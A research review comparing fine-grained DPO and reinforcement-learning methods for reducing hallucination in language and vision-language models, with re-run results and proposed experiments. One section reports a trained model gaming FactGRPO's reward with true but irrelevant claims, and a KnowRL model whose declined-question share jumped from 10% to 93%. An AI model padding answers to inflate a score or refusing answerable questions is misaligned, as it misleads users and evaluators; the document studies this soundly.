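Models that describe images often mention objects that are not there. RLHF-V (2024) was an early attempt to fix this with labels on parts of a response. People corrected the errors in a model's descriptions, and each corrected description became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as concentrating DPO's updates on the wrong segments and their corrections. The method is therefore a form of DPO weighted by people's judgements of what was false.

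Training LLaVA-1.5-13B with RLHF-V on only 1,400 corrected examples reduced the share of its descriptions that contained a hallucination from 31.8% to 25.1% on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images. The share of the objects present that the descriptions mentioned also fell, from 51.9% to 46.1%. Yang and colleagues don't list a version of RLHF-V with equal weights, so these figures don't show what the weights contributed.

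In OPA-DPO, the method Yang and colleagues propose, GPT-4V scores every sentence in a description for hallucination and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The scores set the weight of each sentence in the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues argue that a correction written by another model is often so improbable under the reference model that DPO can hardly learn it. Ordinary DPO left the average log-probability of 200 heavily revised descriptions almost unchanged. OPA-DPO therefore first fine-tunes the model on the corrected descriptions and on good reference answers, then uses the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

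| LLaVA-1.5 model | Full method | Equal weights | No fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 11.6% | 12.6% | 22.6% |
| 13B | 12.8% | 14.6% | 27.5% |

The table gives the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination. Using equal weights raised that share by 1.0 and 1.8 points, differences that chance could produce with about 1,000 images. This test also removed a second set of weights, which made the model attend more to the image where the model had misread it. Leaving out the fine-tuning raised the share by 11.0 and 14.7 points.

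Yang and colleagues attribute the larger effect to making the training data resemble the model's own output. But the fine-tuning also teaches the model from correct descriptions. Fine-tuning alone reduced the 7B model's hallucination rate from 34.7% to 23.2%, about as much as DPO alone did, so the larger effect may be the sum of the two. Training on better-informed text made the biographies in Lin and colleagues' study less accurate, but in image description the model can get the missing information from the picture.

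### SENTINEL: one sentence at a time

SENTINEL, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, keeps the ordinary DPO loss but changes the preference pairs. The model proposes several possible next sentences for an image description. Software extracts the objects each sentence mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the image. SENTINEL labels a sentence hallucinated if both detectors agree that one of its objects is absent, and ignores objects on which they disagree. Each pair contains a clean sentence and a hallucinated one that follow the same text. SENTINEL then adds the clean sentence to the description and repeats the process.

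The text before the two sentences is identical, so its gradients cancel exactly, as they do for the shared opening "Marie Curie was born in". The label still covers a whole response, but the response is only one sentence long. SENTINEL therefore makes credit assignment easier for DPO without labelling any tokens.

To test this, the researchers also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same number of pairs of complete descriptions, about 8,600, assembling the chosen descriptions entirely from clean sentences and the rejected ones from hallucinated sentences. On Object HalBench, training on complete descriptions reduced the share of outputs with a hallucination from 52.7% to 10.1%, while training on single sentences reduced it to 4.3%. False sentences in the chosen descriptions cannot explain this gap, because the detectors had found none. Shorter pairs with a shared context apparently help even when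 the response-level label is correct for every sentence.

The paper bases its objection to Mask-DPO on a test that varied the sentences before each pair. The hallucination rate after training was 4.3% when those sentences were clean, 8.6% when they were the model's usual output, and 14.3% when they were hallucinated. Mask-DPO keeps false sentences in the context, so it may lose some of its benefit in the same way.

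However, the researchers did not train a model with Mask-DPO, and even hallucinated contexts reduced the rate from 52.7% to 14.3%. Removing an invented object from the second sentence of an image description made further inventions less likely, but this effect may be weaker in factual writing, because the claims in a biography often depend less on one another.

In *Context Blindness in DPO*, another group (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) later trained models on SENTINEL's data. SENTINEL's method gave a hallucination rate of 5.9%, close to the published 4.3%. Removing the preceding text from the same pairs raised the rate to 27.4%. Both runs used the same sentences and labels, so the context accounts for the whole difference. One plausible reason is that a sentence from the middle of a description, shown without its context, teaches the model how to begin a description, while most hallucinations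 come later.

Ko and colleagues also found that a trained model's preference for the clean sentence hardly grew when they supplied the context. Training with context evidently improves what the model writes, even though the implicit rewards barely depend on the context. They added a loss term that rewards a larger preference when the context is present, which lowered the rate from 5.9% to 4.8%.

### Finer labels, own samples and matched pairs compared

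The next table compares the three possible causes. The figures are the share of unsupported facts for FactAlign and the share of responses with a hallucination for the other methods. Each cell shows the result without the change and then with it.

| Method and test | Finer labels | Closer to the model's own output | Pairs that differ in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAlign, LongFact | 26.7% → 21.6% | 21.6% → 20.4% | – |
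| BALTO (8B), RAGTruth | 8.0% → 1.6% | – | – |
| BALTO (8B), FinLLM-Eval | 8.3% → 7.5% | – | – |
| OPA-DPO (7B), AMBER | 12.6% → 11.6% | 22.6% → 11.6% | – |
| SENTINEL, Object HalBench | – | 4.8% → 4.3% | 10.1% → 4.3% |

Finer labels reduced errors in every test, but the reduction ranged from 8% to 80% of the remaining errors, so they don't reliably produce large gains.

It is harder to tell whether training on the model's own output helps. In FactAlign, new samples mostly helped the model state more facts, which raised F1@100 by 9.4 points but precision by only 1.2. In OPA-DPO, the step that brings the training data closer to the model's output also adds training, so the two effects are hard to separate. SENTINEL has a cleaner test. GPT-4 rewrote both sentences of each pair in another style, and this made little difference. But the rewriting changed only the wording, and the errors still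 came from the model.

BALTO's comparison also includes ordinary DPO, which produced error-free answers on RAGTruth 52.4% of the time, compared with 92.0% for response-level GRPO. GRPO samples new responses throughout training, which may explain much of this gap, but the two methods also have different losses.

One advantage of Mask-DPO over these experiments is that its two runs used the same pairs of the model's own answers, so neither of the other two causes can explain the difference between the runs. The strength of training could still explain it, as with the sentence loss in FactAlign and the weights in OPA-DPO.

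### Re-running five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published re-runs of five methods. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, uses DPO on whole responses, and FactAlign adds sentence labels. The other three use reinforcement learning. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers and appropriate refusals, while FactGRPO, by Chen and colleagues, rewards the share and number of supported claims in long answers. Amatya and colleagues re-ran response-level DPO both as part of FLAME and as the standard pipeline that Lin and colleagues compared with FLAME, but they did not re-run Mask-DPO.

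The table shows how much each method improved on its own baseline, in percentage points. Huang and Chen trained for one round in the published FactAlign experiment without general data, but the re-run used three.

| Method | Measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, 70B, against standard DPO | FActScore, biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, released model | F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
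| FactAlign, retrained without general data | F1@100 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy when answering | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO, a tenth of the training steps | Precision, biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision, short answers | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's advantage over standard DPO does not mean that response-level DPO improved factuality. Standard DPO lowered the biography score from 53.9 to 51.6 in the re-run, and DPO with factuality rankings lowered it from 54.6 to 54.2. The published scores follow the same pattern. FLAME's DPO data also contain pairs that reward following instructions, so its factuality pairs may have done little more than reduce the loss in factuality. Tian and colleagues, who trained only on factuality pairs, found large gains.

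The released FactAlign model gained 2.68 points (95% interval 1.28 to 4.15). Its answers contained 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, and its precision rose by 5.5 points, close to the 6.6 in the original paper. The gain is therefore real, though smaller than in the original paper by the main measure. The retrained model lost 2.64 points (95% interval −4.49 to −0.90), but it was a small Gemma model trained without the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had already reported that removing those data made the model overfit and repeat itself. Neither result shows whether the sentence labels helped, because Amatya and colleagues did not train a version of FactAlign without them.

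In a reproduction of KnowRL, accuracy on difficult short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as published, but this gain can mislead because the measure leaves out refusals. The share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, updating small sets of added weights instead of the whole model. None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. On biographies, web searches supported 35.1% of the untrained model's claims, 33.8% of FLAME's and 34.3% of FactAlign's. On more general factual requests, the untrained model scored 61.8%, FLAME 62.1% and FactAlign 59.8%. None of these differences from the untrained model is statistically significant. FactAlign, which uses sentence labels, showed no clear advantage over FLAME, which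 does not, although the two methods also differ in their losses and data.

Claim labels also created an incentive to include irrelevant claims, which a judgement of the whole response might have caught. FactGRPO's reward counts any supported claim, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. Its factuality score was 0.93 out of 1. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the other methods that gave long answers had a similar problem.

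### How far to trust a gain of a few points

A gain of a few points can come from the measurement alone. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points, with an interval from about −2 to +5. Their first estimate of FactAlign's gain, 2.72 points, came from separate scoring sessions and fell within that interval. The gain became convincing only when they scored both models together on the same prompts. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

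Excluding KnowRL and the much shorter FactGRPO run, the positive gains in the re-runs were about a quarter to a half of the published gains. If the other gains shrank as much, FactAlign's 4 points from sentence labels would fall to 1 or 2, and Mask-DPO's 9.1 points would fall to between 2 and 5. Mask-DPO's 2.1-point gain by FActScore would become too small to detect with 177 questions. These estimates are rough because a comparison within one paper uses the same data and judge for both models, which avoids some causes of shrinkage. Such a comparison is still affected by chance differences between training runs, which Amatya and colleagues could not measure because they trained each method once.

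Failed re-runs also call for some caution. Several used less training than the originals or had to replace unreleased parts, so they may have missed real effects. They are a reason to be less confident in a published gain of 2 to 4 points, but they don't show that the true gain is zero.

Errors by the automatic checkers may limit what claim labels can achieve. Two of the researchers examined 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so many rejected claims were in fact supported. A training method that treats every rejected claim as false would make some true statements less likely. In BALTO's tests, labelling true claims as false did more damage than any other kind of labelling error.

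## Experiments that would separate the two accounts

The published results fit two accounts of plain DPO. The first, which builds on Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, is that DPO learns which claims were good by averaging over many pairs, and that claim labels mainly reduce the amount of data needed. The second, which builds on the objection of Gu and colleagues, is that updates that push in the wrong direction leave errors in the trained model that only claim labels can remove.

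Researchers have run parts of three of the four tests proposed in the table, but no published study appears to have run any of them in full.

| Test | If DPO already assigns credit | If it needs claim labels | Parts already run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find false words by their token scores | The scores add to what the reference model's uncertainty shows | The scores do no better than those from shuffled labels | The uncertainty baseline |
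| 2. Track true claims in rejected responses | They gain on the false claims beside them | They fall as much as the false claims, unless a mask protects them | None |
| 3. Compare masks of equal size | A mask made from DPO's own scores nearly matches a fact-checker's | Only the fact-checker's mask beats a random one | A random mask, on general preferences |
| 4. Vary the number of pairs and claims | Plain DPO catches up, but more slowly on long responses | Plain DPO levels off below masked DPO | Masked DPO with three amounts of data |

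### A template: swapping one word

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) devised a simple way to see which tokens receive credit. They wanted a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. They described each person in a separate prompt and used the model's log-probabilities under that prompt as the person's rewards. This works well only if the rewards depend on the relevant words.

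In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a short text about having spaghetti and a copy with "pancakes" instead. They computed each token's log-probability under two prompts, one specifying that it was morning and one leaving the time blank, and took the difference. They then measured how much this difference changed between the two texts and expressed each change in standard deviations from the average over the text.

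| Profile in the prompt | Words swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 | 3.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf / ski (same text) | 3.31 | 2.86 |
| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 | 3.13 |
| Favours stricter gun control | less / more | 2.09 | 1.77 |

The largest changes were at the swapped words. But the change is exactly zero at every token before the first swap, because the two texts are identical up to there. In the breakfast example, 13 of about 24 tokens come before the swap, which lowers the average and makes the swapped word stand out more. Blair and Larson also used absolute values, so a model that rated spaghetti as more suitable for the morning could have produced the same result. They tested prompts on four handwritten texts, so the experiment doesn't show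 whether DPO training has the same effect.

The design is easy to adapt to DPO. The trained model replaces the profile prompt, the frozen reference model replaces the empty prompt, and a token's score is $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for it. The test is whether "London" gets a lower signed score than "Paris" after "She moved to". Both words follow the same text, so its value cancels and the comparison depends only on the words and what they lead to.

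*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) provides enough material to run the swap test on a large scale. For the paper, ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted six types of error into about 35,000 accurate passages and marked every change. Based on the paper's averages, the passages contain around 100,000 errors, of which roughly 15,000 replace a single name, date or other entity. Because these errors are planted and the wording is another model's, the swap test should come before a test on natural mistakes, not replace it.

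### Test 1: finding false words by their scores

The full test needs responses that the reference model wrote and in which people have marked the false words. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a convenient choice because two public datasets already include its responses. A researcher would train a copy of the model with DPO on factuality pairs from other prompts, then compute token scores for the marked responses.

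*RAGTruth* (2024) provides word-level labels on text that models wrote from supplied documents. *LUMINA* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 17,790 responses from six models, and also uses a later extension with responses from Llama-3-8B. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public dataset of its kind with human labels fine enough for token-level tests. The dataset's responses also contain plenty of errors. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers in the question-answering part contain a hallucination, compared with 4.4% of GPT-4's.

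RAGTruth's errors either contradict a document in the prompt or aren't supported by it, so a model can find them without knowing any facts. FavaBench, the human-labelled benchmark of Mishra and colleagues, is closer to the Curie example because its annotators checked claims against the web. It has 600 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama-2 models. Two annotators labelled each response, and they agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error.

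A third option is the dataset from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to find hallucinated spans in answers in 14 languages. Each record names the model that wrote the answer (*Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers*, 2025), so researchers can select answers from open models such as Falcon 7B. A span gets a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators marked it and a "soft" one if at least one did (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). If DPO's scores located errors in RAGTruth but not in the other two datasets, DPO would have taught the model to check a response against the prompt but not which facts are true.

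A suitable measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Here, the error score is the token score with its sign reversed. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. If 2.8% of tokens were hallucinated, as in BALTO's financial answers, a detector that flagged 80% of those tokens and 20% of the others would have an AUROC of 0.8, but only about one in ten flagged tokens would be hallucinated. Researchers should also report precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated.

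Snel and Oh (2025) have already measured the baseline on RAGTruth in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They recomputed the next-token predictions of four open models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, and tested entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, and perplexity, which is higher when the model gave the actual token a lower probability. Both had AUROCs close to 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated span but were barely better than chance on later tokens.

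If the derivation is right, DPO's scores should follow the same pattern, with a penalty on the word that makes a claim false and scores near zero on the words after it. The median span in RAGTruth is six to eight tokens long. A method that ranked the first token of a seven-token span perfectly but scored the other six at random would have an AUROC of only 0.57 over the whole span, so the main comparison should use first tokens. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that annotators often disagree about exactly where a span begins, so a low score one or two tokens away should get partial credit.

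The scores would be evidence of credit if combining them with entropy gave better predictions than entropy alone, even if they didn't beat entropy by themselves. Snel and Oh reversed any signal whose average AUROC was below 0.5. The DPO test must fix the sign in advance, because otherwise a model that had made false words more probable could count as a success.

Training a second DPO model on the same pairs with shuffled labels would show how much of the result arises simply because training disturbs uncertain tokens. Comparing false names with true names, and false dates with true dates, would control for differences between types of token, which could raise the AUROC even if the implicit rewards didn't track factual accuracy. *Se-DPO* cites earlier work in which implicit rewards gave too much importance to punctuation and line breaks.

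### Test 2: true claims in rejected responses

Gu and colleagues counted the correct and false sentences in their models' new answers but did not measure how the probability of true claims in rejected responses changed.

Researchers could set aside several hundred questions that no model trains on. The untrained model would write 32 answers to each, and a checker would pick the best and worst, as it would for training. People would then verify the claims, since automatic checkers reject many true ones. Researchers would record the per-token log-probability of each claim under the untrained model, the plain DPO model and the masked one.

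DPO often lowers the probability of whole responses, so the change in the probability of the true claims has to be compared with the change for the false claims in the same rejected responses. Suppose plain DPO lowers the true claims by 0.1 per token and the false ones by 0.4. The true claims have fallen by 0.3 less, so DPO has assigned some credit correctly. If both fall by 0.25, the model has learned to avoid poor answers without learning which parts of them were true.

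The experiment should use new questions. On a training question, plain DPO has directly lowered the probability of the exact sentence about Irène, so both accounts allow for a fall. On a new question, no update has acted directly on the sentence, and "rejected" only records how the checker ranked the answer. If true claims fell as much as false ones on new questions, the wrong pushes would have spread to other facts, as the second account requires.

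A true sentence in a rejected response often follows false ones, which may affect its probability. Researchers should therefore measure that probability with the sentence placed directly after the question, as well as in its original position. They should also test several wordings of each claim, because an update that favours one wording can make another less probable.

Gu and colleagues compared their untrained and masked models by having ANAH-v2 pick the best of 256 answers to each question. The untrained model scored 81.0% and the masked model 94.1%. They conclude that training changed the model's knowledge, because otherwise the gap would have closed as the number of samples grew. But the masked model also writes shorter answers, and leaving out risky claims could produce the same gap. The comparison did not include plain DPO, so it can't show what the mask contributed.

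### Test 3: masks of equal size

The Mask-DPO experiment compares a mask with no mask, so it can't show whether the mask helps because of what it removes or because it changes the strength of training. Four masks on identical pairs would separate these explanations:

- The true mask is the one Mask-DPO uses, based on a fact-checker's verdicts.
- The random mask removes the same number of tokens from each response, whatever their truth.
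- The inverted mask also removes the same number of tokens, but takes them from true sentences in the chosen response and false ones in the rejected response.
- The score mask removes the sentences that an ordinary DPO model scores lowest in the chosen response and highest in the rejected one.

In the Curie pair, an inverted mask might remove the sentences about Warsaw and Vienna, leaving both wrong pushes in place. Both accounts predict the inverted mask will do worse than a random one. If it doesn't, masking probably works by changing the strength of training.

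The scale of the loss also has to stay fixed. Researchers could rescale each mask as *Se-DPO* rescales its weights, so that if a mask keeps 15 of 20 tokens, each kept token gets a weight of 4/3. This keeps the total weight the same as in plain DPO but increases the weight of each remaining token. No rescaling can preserve both, so the more important control is the random mask, which changes both in the same way as the true mask.

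*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* shows why the masks must remove equal amounts of text. In a count of tokens, the 52 most frequent types made up 37.6% of the total. Random sets that covered the same share contained about 20,900 types on average, compared with only 50 in the training experiment. The researchers drew 1,000 of these matched sets but did not train models with them.

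The number of masked types also made a large difference. Masking about 50 frequent types had beaten plain DPO, but masking about 25 gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both below plain DPO. A gain at one mask size could easily disappear at another, so the experiment should compare the four masks at more than one size.

The score mask is the most informative of the four because it uses no fact-checking. To make it fairly, researchers would train DPO on half the pairs, use that model to mask the other half, and then swap the halves. Otherwise "London" might score well only because the model had learned to favour the response that contained it. If the score mask produced most of the true mask's gain, the response-level labels must already have contained most of the useful credit. If it did no better than the random mask, DPO's scores would not have reflected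 what the fact-checker found.

The test also needs more questions than the 177 that Gu and colleagues used. If the difference between two models' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-point average difference would be nearly three standard errors with about 800 questions. Each mask should have several training runs, since average scores could also differ by about two points between runs by chance.

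### Test 4: more pairs and longer responses

If DPO assigns credit to tokens by averaging over many pairs, plain DPO should improve relative to masked DPO as the number of pairs grows. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) similarly argues that, for code, DPO can learn token-level rewards but needs a large training set to learn them accurately.

The benefit of masking should also grow with response length. In the earlier averaging model, a mask multiplies the net push on a true claim by about 1.8 when each response has four claims, by 4 when it has 20, and by 9 when it has 100.

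A reasonable design would be to train plain and masked DPO on 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 pairs, with four or 20 claims per response. An easy first comparison would be to train plain DPO on the smaller sets that Gu and colleagues used for Mask-DPO. They found that new topics helped more than extra questions on the same topics, so each increase in data should add the same number of new topics per added pair.

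Length is harder to vary on its own, because questions that call for long answers may also be more difficult. Researchers could avoid this by cutting the same long biographies after four or 20 claims and ranking the shortened versions again. Longer responses also give masked DPO more verdicts per pair. A run with five times as many short pairs would equalise the number of labelled claims and show whether the extra verdicts explain the difference.

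The number of pairs plain DPO needs to match masked DPO, as a multiple of the number masked DPO uses, is more informative than the gap between their scores. That gap could narrow under either account, since both methods will eventually run out of room to improve. If averaging supplies the credit, some multiple will always be enough, and it will be larger for longer responses. No multiple will be enough if plain DPO levels off at a lower score.

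Such a plateau could mean that some true claims appear mostly in poor responses, or that the masked objective describes factual accuracy better than a comparison of whole responses does. The second test could help distinguish these causes, because only the first cause implies that true claims in rejected responses keep losing probability as the data grows.
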